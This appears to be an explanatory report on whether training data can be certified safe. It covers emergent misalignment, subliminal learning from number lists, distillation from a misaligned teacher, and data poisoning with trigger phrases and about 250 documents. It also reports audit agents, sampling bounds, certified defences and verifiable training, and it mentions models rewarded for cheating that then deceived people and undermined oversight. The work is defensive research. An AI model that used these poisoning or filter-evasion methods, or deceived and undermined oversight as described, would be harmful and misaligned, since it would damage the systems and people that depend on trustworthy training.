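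Ordinary data can have a milder version of this effect. Egler and colleagues recount that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, can interfere with a model's safeguards.

Later experiments found the same thing in other models. Maini and colleagues' standard model refused far fewer harmful requests after training on mathematics problems. Egler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on text in Kashmiri, and it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests afterwards, although its answers were not very useful or coherent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on harmless human-written datasets. Within five to ten training steps, it became slightly incoherent and began to give some misaligned answers.

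No content classifier, however accurate, could have caught this data, because it contains nothing harmful. The damage comes from how the training changes behavior the model learned earlier. Testing the finished model, as Microsoft and OpenAI do, is the right kind of check, but it only covers the questions in the test.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some of these answers endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny.

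*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code requested for an educational purpose, did not produce the effect.

The second control is a problem for content labels because a program that scans code for vulnerabilities would flag this harmless dataset as well as the harmful one. In the harmless dataset, the assistant provides an example of a flaw because the user wants one, while in the harmful dataset it inserts a flaw, without saying so, into code that somebody may rely on. A classifier that read the whole exchange could in principle tell the two apart, but it would have to judge the assistant's apparent intent.

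Wang and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For every question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong-answer datasets made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

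They measured this with 44 questions from Betley and colleagues, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. An answer that only wished for more power did not count.

The rate of misbehaviour varies widely with the model and the questions. Turner and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with 14 billion parameters, and 99% of the answers were coherent. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad answers about medicine or sport. The resulting models had an average misalignment rate of 83.3% on questions about those two subjects, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Some of those questions were the same kind the models had trained on, so the figure does not measure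 how far misalignment spreads.

To measure how misalignment spreads, Askin and colleagues built datasets for 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance, sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique, summarising). Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A safety test made up only of requests for advice could therefore underestimate misalignment in a model fine-tuned on bad critiques.

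A better classifier could catch much of this data. Some of the obviously wrong answers are absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, WildGuard separated good career advice from bad almost perfectly. But the classifier has to look for errors rather than hate or violence, and spotting a subtle error in a legal answer takes a lawyer or a model that is good at law. The subtly wrong answers also caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

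Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem without a dataset of bad answers. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned in many of the subjects. The model wrote the answers itself during training, so an auditor would have had to examine the grader rather than a dataset.

These results all come from artificial data in which the answers are wrong on purpose. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on real programming tasks, the models scored 0% on the 44 questions but deceived people and undermined oversight more often. An ordinary dataset with some mistakes may do much less damage than these experiments suggest, or it may do damage that the standard questions miss.

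### What changes inside the model

Bad car advice and bank robbery have little in common as subjects. To find out what connects them for the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens, on GPT-4o's internal activity. It had 2.1 million latents. They then worked as follows:

1. They recorded how active each latent was on the 44 questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
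2. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered GPT-4o along each of these directions and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.

In ordinary text, the strongest of the ten latents activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several of the other latents activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

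Their explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to predict many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice reinforces any change that makes bad advice more probable. One easy change is to strengthen a character who would give such advice, which also strengthens the character's other habits. The reasoning models provide some support for this explanation, because they occasionally adopted a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

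*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests a link between such stories and misalignment, but it doesn't show that a model trained without them would not become misaligned. Testing that would require training such a model, and filtering out every story with a villain would remove a large part of literature from the training data.

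*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different account, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But the model does seem to lose something during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined latents whose activity had fallen, and found that reactivating some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. Suppressing the same latents in the original model often did little harm. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.

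Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment at that level.

Suppose half of 6,000 health answers are wrong. A classifier with 80% recall and no false positives would remove 2,400 of the 3,000 wrong answers, and the remaining 600 would make up 17% of the filtered dataset. That might be low enough to avoid visible misalignment, but it is far above the level at which the internal change began. Wang and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a safe limit.

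The misalignment is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues found that good examples of almost any task worked. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining may suppress the spread of a bad habit to other tasks without removing the habit itself. Developers also need to know that a model is misaligned in order to repair it.

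### Subliminal learning

For emergent misalignment, a sufficiently expert reader could find something wrong with the training examples. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which there seems to be nothing to find. In their best-known experiment, one language model, the teacher, has an instruction to love owls. The experiment then runs like this:

1. The teacher receives short lists of numbers and continues each list with a few more.
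2. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. A second model, the student, starts from the same base model as the teacher but without the instruction. The researchers fine-tune it on the lists that remain.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) replicated the effect using a preference for cats and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose it in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats chose it in 91.1%. The increase therefore came from the teacher's preference and not from training on numbers alone.

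A little mathematics makes this less mysterious. Let $s^*$ be the teacher's instruction, $\theta_0$ the shared starting weights, and $p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ and instruction $s$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, write the student's expected loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

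The second term measures how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two match. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Training can reproduce those changes in the student by adjusting its weights until it behaves as if it had the instruction too, and it then also behaves that way when the subject is animals.

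*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides evidence for this explanation. When the researchers removed a single direction from the teacher's internal activity while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead added the direction to a model given no instruction, a student trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference.

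This would also explain why the teacher and student in the number experiment had to come from the same base model, as Cloud and colleagues reported. A direction that represents owls in one model, and happens to favour certain numbers, need not do both in a model with different weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later qualified this condition slightly, finding weak transfer between different base models.

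The effect also varies with the model and the prompt. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), an instruction given to the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on details of the prompt. One student said "wolf" 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it said "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, so a test with the empty prompt would have shown very little of the effect.

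The title of that paper refers to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many directions LoRA's addition to the weights can use, and $\alpha$ scales that addition. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that LoRA caused the transfer.

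Feng and colleagues corrected this by choosing the best learning rate for each rank. Transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, the student trained at the lowest rank named the cat 87% of the time, while the fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point also strengthened the effect. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference when the dataset was much larger. Calling the result an "artifact" is therefore too strong, though Nief and colleagues were right that it depends on the training settings.

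One proposed remedy for emergent misalignment is a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state, but Feng and colleagues found that such penalties made subliminal learning worse.

No label on a single example could have caught the owl data, because no reader could connect a list such as "654, 823, 571" with owls. The signal is in the dataset as a whole. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers generated new lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and these retained 40 to 92% of the effect in a small model. An auditor who had lists from the same model without the instruction could perhaps notice the odd frequencies, but couldn't tell from them what the trait was. The same file may also be almost harmless when used to train a different base model. A useful label would have to record which model wrote the data and what state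 that model was in.

Such records matter because models now generate a lot of training data. In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI suggests collecting a large model's answers and training a smaller model on them.

### A misaligned teacher

A fondness for owls harms nobody, but misalignment can travel the same way. Askin and colleagues made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad answers in one subject, and then had it answer harmless questions on a wide range of subjects. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked every answer and removed those that were misaligned or incoherent, using stricter thresholds than in the later tests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers:

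| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Teacher | 83.3% |
| Student trained on the teacher's filtered answers to varied questions | 57.6% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers to mathematics problems | 25.6% |
| Student trained on its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% |

The filter may not have been good enough. Feng and colleagues discuss a related experiment, phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a hidden preference also answers ordinary questions. People and language models could often find subtle traces of the preference in the filtered data. A more careful judge might therefore have removed more of what misled these students. The varied questions also gave more opportunity for such traces than mathematics did.

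That explanation fits the last row less well, because those students never trained on anything the teacher wrote. In a variant with a larger model, Gemini also filtered the student's own answers for misalignment before they could affect its training. It discarded 15 to 20% of them, and the student became just as misaligned as without the filter.

In another variant, the text consisted of the published correct answers to the mathematics problems, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student still reached 21.8%. The text was harmless, and the harmful part of the training signal was the teacher's probabilities, which a content classifier never receives. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on both the teacher's alignment and the data's content.

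### Predicting what the data will do to a model

If the harm lies in the data's effect on the model, a screen can try to measure that effect directly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to do this for a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Given a description of the trait, a program records the model's internal activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, then averages each set of recordings. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

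To screen a training example, the developer compares its answer with the one the model would have given anyway, as Kowal and colleagues do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result the projection difference. A large value means that training on the example would probably pull the model towards the trait. According to *Persona vectors*, the method can flag whole datasets as well as single examples.

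The researchers also tested the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that the method found examples that promote evil, sycophancy or made-up facts, even when the examples did not look obviously problematic to a person. According to the textbook, it also catches problems that ordinary filters based on language models miss.

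That is an advantage over content labels, but a list of striking finds does not show what share of the damaging examples the screen catches or how many harmless ones it flags. A developer would need both figures to certify a dataset. The screen also works only for traits that somebody has thought to describe. Its scores are specific to one model, so a dataset that passes for one base model would need a new check for another.

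Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, does not require the auditor to guess the trait. It uses the equation above in reverse. If the data came from a model with a hidden instruction, then the instruction that makes the data most probable should be the hidden one. Searching through all possible sentences is hopeless, so SALVE takes a detour:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the instruction would normally go, and trains only those vectors to make the dataset more probable.
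2. It asks the model to repeat its instructions, which turns the vectors into ordinary sentences.
3. It builds up the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict a sample of the data.

SALVE recovered 20 instructions from number lists generated by teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. Seven standard prompt-search methods, each tried 20 times on the same lists, never named it. SALVE also identified the animal from lists that had barely changed the student model, including lists from two Llama models. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the Llama students, the preference appeared. A dataset that seems harmless in one training run can therefore still contain the trait.

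They then tested SALVE on preference data selected to make models sycophantic or malicious. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts produced a text from which a second model could guess the trait. On randomly chosen preference data, the texts were almost always generic and the guesses almost always failed. That test covered only five models with three attempts each, which is too few to establish a false alarm rate of 1%. The texts can also contain made-up content, such as one text's warning about being judgmental towards carbs. A single instruction can describe only a dataset's most prominent effect, so a weaker effect could go unnoticed.

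### Auditing the whole job

Egler and colleagues gave the screening task to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, working as an AI agent with no special training for the task. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run safety tests and write programs. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

They tested it on eight models that they had fine-tuned to be harmful, using methods from earlier research, and on five harmless ones. Each model went through 20 separate audits with each set of tools:

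| Tools | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a safety test that the agent can adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

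The agent did best when it could form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the model. When it could only read the data, its detection rate was 23.1%, less than half of the best result. Because the more effective audit also tests the trained model, a certificate based on it would have to cover the model as well as the data.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on a single audit. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. In the last row, allowing that false alarm raises the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. With the same tools except the ability to run code, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate was only 4.2%. A provider with thousands of customers would need a far larger test to choose a threshold.

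The agent found every kind of harmful model at least some of the time, but it was worst at detecting subliminal learning. When it flagged the model trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, its reason was often partly mistaken. The prompts insisted on "just the numbers", and the agent thought this was a trick to get around the model's refusals.

The agent gave high scores to a harmless dataset about proteins and disease because it judged the medical information to be false, which looks like a plain mistake. Other false alarms had some basis. The model trained on Kashmiri text refused less reliably than before, and one trained on educational insecure code could help someone exploit a flaw. Whether these count as errors depends on whether the audit is meant to detect bad intentions or a less safe model. A provider probably wants to know about both, but it would ban a customer only for bad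 intentions.

When attacks are rare, false positives can outnumber true ones, as with rare harmful documents in a web crawl. Suppose that one fine-tuning job in a thousand is malicious. Among 100,000 jobs, an auditor with these rates would catch 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 999 benign ones, so about 5% of its flags would be correct.

Checking the flagged jobs a second time is affordable, though. An audit that only read the data and questioned the models cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Egler and colleagues also had another agent review ten such audits and investigate further before giving a final score. With the same two tools, this extra review raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

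## What can be proved about a dataset and the model trained on it

The detection rates in that audit come from experiments on 13 models, and a new kind of attack could lower them. A mathematical proof doesn't have this weakness, because its conclusion holds whenever its assumptions do. Researchers have proved several useful results about training data, but for each one we need to check whether the assumptions hold for real data.

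### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor reads $n$ documents drawn at random from a filtered corpus and finds nothing harmful. If a share $p$ of the corpus is harmful, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline case is

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

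When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for such effects.

If all 10,000 sampled documents are clean, the bound is 0.03%, so a corpus of 400 million could still contain up to 120,000 harmful documents. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. If the auditor finds one harmful document, the limit rises to about 4.7/$n$, or 190,000 documents. Deleting that document and drawing new samples until one is clean would not lower the limit, because enough attempts would produce a clean sample from almost any corpus.

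The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful document. If reviewers catch only a share $r$ of those they read, the bound becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{r\,n}.$$

If $r$ is 80%, up to 150,000 harmful documents could remain, and if $r$ is 50%, up to 240,000 could. For a kind of harm that reviewers never recognise, $r$ is zero and there is no bound on how many could remain.

Vets have the same problem when they test some of the animals in a country to show that a disease is absent. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a further complication, which is that animals from the same herd resemble each other and so provide less information than animals chosen independently. If the vet tests $b$ animals per herd, the sample is worth less by a factor of

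$$D=1+(b-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar animals in a herd are. Web pages come in herds too. An auditor who picked 100 websites and read 100 pages on each would have read 10,000 pages, but with $\rho$ at 0.1 they would be worth only about 920 independent ones. The limit would then be roughly 1.3 million harmful documents.

Auditors can also concentrate on the riskiest items, for example by reading more of the documents that a classifier scored just below its threshold. This makes the sample more informative if auditors know how much riskier those documents are, but it doesn't help with harmful documents that the classifier gave an ordinary score.

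### Why a few hundred documents can matter

A limit of 120,000 documents in 400 million still allows enough documents that they could affect a model. Data poisoning, in which someone plants items in the training data to give the model a hidden or harmful behaviour, can work with far fewer.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share.

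Anthropic notes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier research found harder to plant. Further training on clean data also weakened the effect in one of the experiments. Still, the result shows that a tiny share of bad data can be harmful.

For image generators, by contrast, *No Safe Dose* found that the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. One possible reason is that a trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so a language model learns nothing from clean documents that conflicts with them, while an image generator learns other ways to draw a person or a street from ordinary images. An audit should therefore report both the number and the proportion of harmful items.

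To show with 95% confidence that a corpus of 400 million documents contains fewer than 250 planted ones, an auditor would need about

$$n\approx\frac{3}{250/400{,}000{,}000}=4.8\text{ million}$$

clean reviews. At a minute each, that is about 45 years of full-time work for one person, which a large company could afford to divide among its staff. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the number rises to 46 million, because the sample has to grow with the corpus while the attacker still needs only 250 documents.

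The harder requirement is that the reviews contain no mistakes. An attacker can try to make planted documents look innocent, and a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for could read one and approve it.

### Certified defences against poisoning

Since finding every planted document is so hard, some researchers have tried to limit the damage that an undetected one can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a simple way to do this for classifiers:

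1. A program assigns each training item to one of $k$ groups, using nothing but the item itself.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. The models vote on each new input, and the most popular answer wins.

Adding or removing one training item changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose nine models judge a comment, and seven call it harmless while two call it harmful. An attacker who plants one item might turn the vote from 7–2 to 6–3, and a second could make it 5–4. Only a third could change the result. The answer is therefore certified against two planted items. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, an answer is safe against $\rho$ additions or removals if

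$$n_1-n_2>2\rho.$$

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single bad item gives the attacker complete control of one model. It doesn't require anyone to find the bad items or define what makes them bad.

The disadvantage is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. With 50 groups, the vote was right 70% of the time, and for half of the test photographs it was right and certified against nine additions or removals. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 56%, and half of the photographs were certified against only five changes. The method worked much better on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. With 3,000 groups of about 20 digits each, accuracy was 93%, and half of the test digits were certified against 509 changes.

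*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) suggests a general rule behind these results. If even the most efficient way of learning a task needs $n$ clean examples, then no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones in a dataset of $N$. The intuition is that with more than that, a random selection of $n$ examples will on average include a poisoned one. The paper proves the rule for some simple classification tasks. If something similar is true of language models, then for abilities that take most of a corpus to learn, no defence could tolerate more than about one poisoned example, since $N/n$ would be close to one.

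A certificate of this kind means that a few changes to the dataset would not have altered the answer. The answer can still be incorrect or harmful. If thousands of documents contain examples of the same harmful behavior, most of the models will learn it and vote for it. In the earlier base-rate example, the classifier with 95% recall left 20,000 harmful documents in the corpus, far more than any of these certificates covers.

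Applying the method to chatbots is difficult for other reasons. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that each token affects all the later ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the first. The number of possible answers also grows exponentially with length, which splits the vote among many slightly different wordings. And a changed answer need not be harmful. Cleaning advice is just as safe if it begins with "To" instead of "You", but it becomes dangerous if it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

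They therefore certify two properties separately. An answer is stable if a given number of changes to the data can't alter any of its tokens, and valid if those changes can't make it include a harmful phrase the developer listed in advance. Validity is more relevant to safety, but the proof covers only the listed phrases, not other ways of saying the same thing.

In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an AI agent using software tools into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a wrong tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. But answering took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3, because 500 models had to vote. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but would require far more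 hardware.

Guarantees for ordinary conversation were weaker. With 20 models trained on human preferences, the basic method guaranteed that, on average, about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same after one change to the data, and less than one token after nine changes. Voting seems to help in practice beyond what the proof covers. Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that altered 10% of the preference data, and it succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models and less than 6% of the time on the ensembles.

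These certificates apply only to data used after pretraining. The 500 models began as copies of the same pretrained model, so a document planted in its pretraining data could influence every vote. To certify pretraining against 250 planted documents, a developer would need to pretrain about 500 models separately, and the certificate would hold only where all of them agreed. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens among them would give each about 12 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model with 600 million parameters, and 500 models of that size voting together would be a poor substitute for one model with 32 billion parameters.

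### Filtering the same corpus repeatedly

Another proposal is to use each model to clean the data for the next. The developer trains a model on a filtered corpus, uses it to filter the corpus again, trains a new model on what is left, and so on.

There is a short argument that this process must come to an end. If each round only removes documents, the corpus can only shrink, and since it is finite it must eventually stop shrinking. At that point the model approves of everything it was trained on. There is also an argument that harmful content falls exponentially. If every round catches at least a share $r$ of the harmful documents that remain, the number after $t$ rounds is at most

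$$h_t\le(1-r)^t\,h_0.$$

With a recall of 80% in each round, five rounds of filtering would reduce 400,000 harmful documents to 128. If each round also removed 1% of the harmless documents, the developer would lose about 5% of those in total, which seems acceptable.

Both arguments are correct, but the second depends on recall staying at 80%. The second round can only catch harmful documents that the first round missed, and these are likely to be harder to detect. If every round uses the same definition of harm and similar training examples, the filters will also tend to make the same mistakes.

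Suppose that 10% of the harmful documents are of a kind that no round recognises. If each round catches the others with a probability of 8/9, recall in the first round is still exactly 80%:

| Round | Harmful documents left, no blind spot | Harmful documents left, 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 44,444 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 40,494 |
| 5 | 128 | 40,006 |

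After the first round, the two cases look identical, so testing the original filter won't distinguish them. By the third round, recall in the second case has dropped to 9%. A developer who saw only that the filter had almost stopped flagging documents might conclude the corpus was clean.

A blind spot could even grow from round to round. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, so each round might produce a slightly worse filter. The final agreement between the model and its corpus is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained entirely on one government's propaganda might approve of all of it.

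People could find the blind spot in the table by reading a random sample of the documents. If 40,000 of 400 million documents were harmful, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This works only if people can recognise harmful documents that the filters can't. They probably could if the filters had trouble with, say, an unusual dialect, but not if the documents were harmful only through their effect on training.

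Cost is also an obstacle if every round needs a full-size model. At the price and speed of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, five rounds would cost about $14 million and take nine months. The method is still a proposal, so nobody knows how quickly recall would fall in practice.

### Proving which data trained a model

A guarantee about a dataset is useless to a customer if the developer trained the model on something else. Three methods could help rule this out. They differ in whom the customer has to trust and how large a model they can handle.

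The first is a training transcript, the record of data and snapshots that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes giving to a verifier. The verifier reruns only a few of the segments between snapshots, since checking all of them would mean repeating the whole training run. The results only have to be close to the recorded snapshots, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

If the verifier checks 30 randomly chosen segments out of 1,000 and all 30 match, the rule of three again gives 95% confidence that the developer faked fewer than about 10% of the 1,000. This assumes that the comparison always exposes a faked segment.

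Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test that can cover every segment. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and then the advantage fades. They measure this as

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen documents}-\text{loss on }d,$$

where $W$ is a snapshot and $d$ a document. If the developer really used $d$ in a given segment, $M$ should jump at the next snapshot. The verifier needs to test only a small sample of documents from each segment. The developer also has to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in a way the verifier can check, which makes it harder to invent a second transcript that ends in the same model.

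These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training, and the experiments included models with up to a billion parameters. But Choi and colleagues say the method is not provably robust. They also think an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a substitution of only a few data points, so a transcript could pass even if the developer had left out 250 planted documents.

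A verifier who receives a transcript also receives the developer's data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the developer hand over only hashes at first. A computing cluster that both sides trust, and that has no permanent storage or connection to the outside world, would then run the checks on the real files.

Secure hardware avoids the need to repeat any training. While training runs, a special chip records and signs hashes of the software, the data and the finished weights. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a working prototype by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and Mithril Security, a start-up. The prototype covers fine-tuning but not training from scratch, and no third party had audited it when the paper was written.

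Many secure environments run only on CPUs. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. The paper proposes doing the heavy computation on ordinary GPUs and rechecking random parts of it in the secure environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. This mode encrypts the connections between chips and lets an outsider verify the set-up remotely. The outsider then has to trust the chip makers instead of the AI developer.

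None of this improves the data. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that their prototype does not detect poisoned datasets. Szyller (2026) describes the result as "garbage in, attested garbage out" in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a lecture at Aalto University.

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust, because they rely on mathematics and reveal neither the data nor the weights, but they are also by far the slowest. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an old image classifier. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and modern language models are far larger than VGG-11.

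Liang and colleagues therefore prove a model's test score instead. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then returns a score and a proof that the committed model achieved it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations, measured separately, not a complete proof for the whole model. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers.

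This approach proves nothing about the training data, but it may be closer to what a customer wants. For example, the auditor could choose a test of refusals and get a proven result about the model's behaviour.

### The missing theorem

Nobody has proved that training on harmless documents produces aligned behaviour. Without such a theorem, a developer could not conclude that a model is aligned, even with perfect labels, a corpus without a single harmful document, and a proof that the model was trained only on that corpus.

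The simplest form of such a theorem would be false, because the student that Askin and colleagues trained on correct mathematics solutions still picked up its teacher's misalignment. A correct theorem would need conditions on the training method, the starting weights and the origin of the data.

It would also need a mathematical definition of alignment. Privacy researchers do have a definition for their own problem, called differential privacy. A training method $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one item and any set of outcomes $S$,

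$$P(A(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(D')\in S).$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that no single item can change the result much, whatever the item contains. Developers can achieve this by adding random noise during training. In principle, this also limits the effect of a planted document, but for 250 planted documents the factor becomes $e^{250\varepsilon}$. That is about 12 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and a number with more than 100 digits if $\varepsilon$ is 1. More importantly, differential privacy limits only how much the model depends on each item. No one has a comparable formula for alignment, which is about whether the model's actions are what its developers and users intended.

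A developer can already apply the rule of three to the model instead of the data. If 10,000 randomly chosen user requests produce no harmful answer, and the reviewers miss nothing, then with 95% confidence the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.03% of such requests. For a service with a million requests a day, that still allows up to 300 harmful answers daily. The bound holds whatever the model was trained on, but only for requests like those in the sample. It does not cover an attacker who chooses the wording or knows a hidden trigger.

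## The commercial incentive to certify training data

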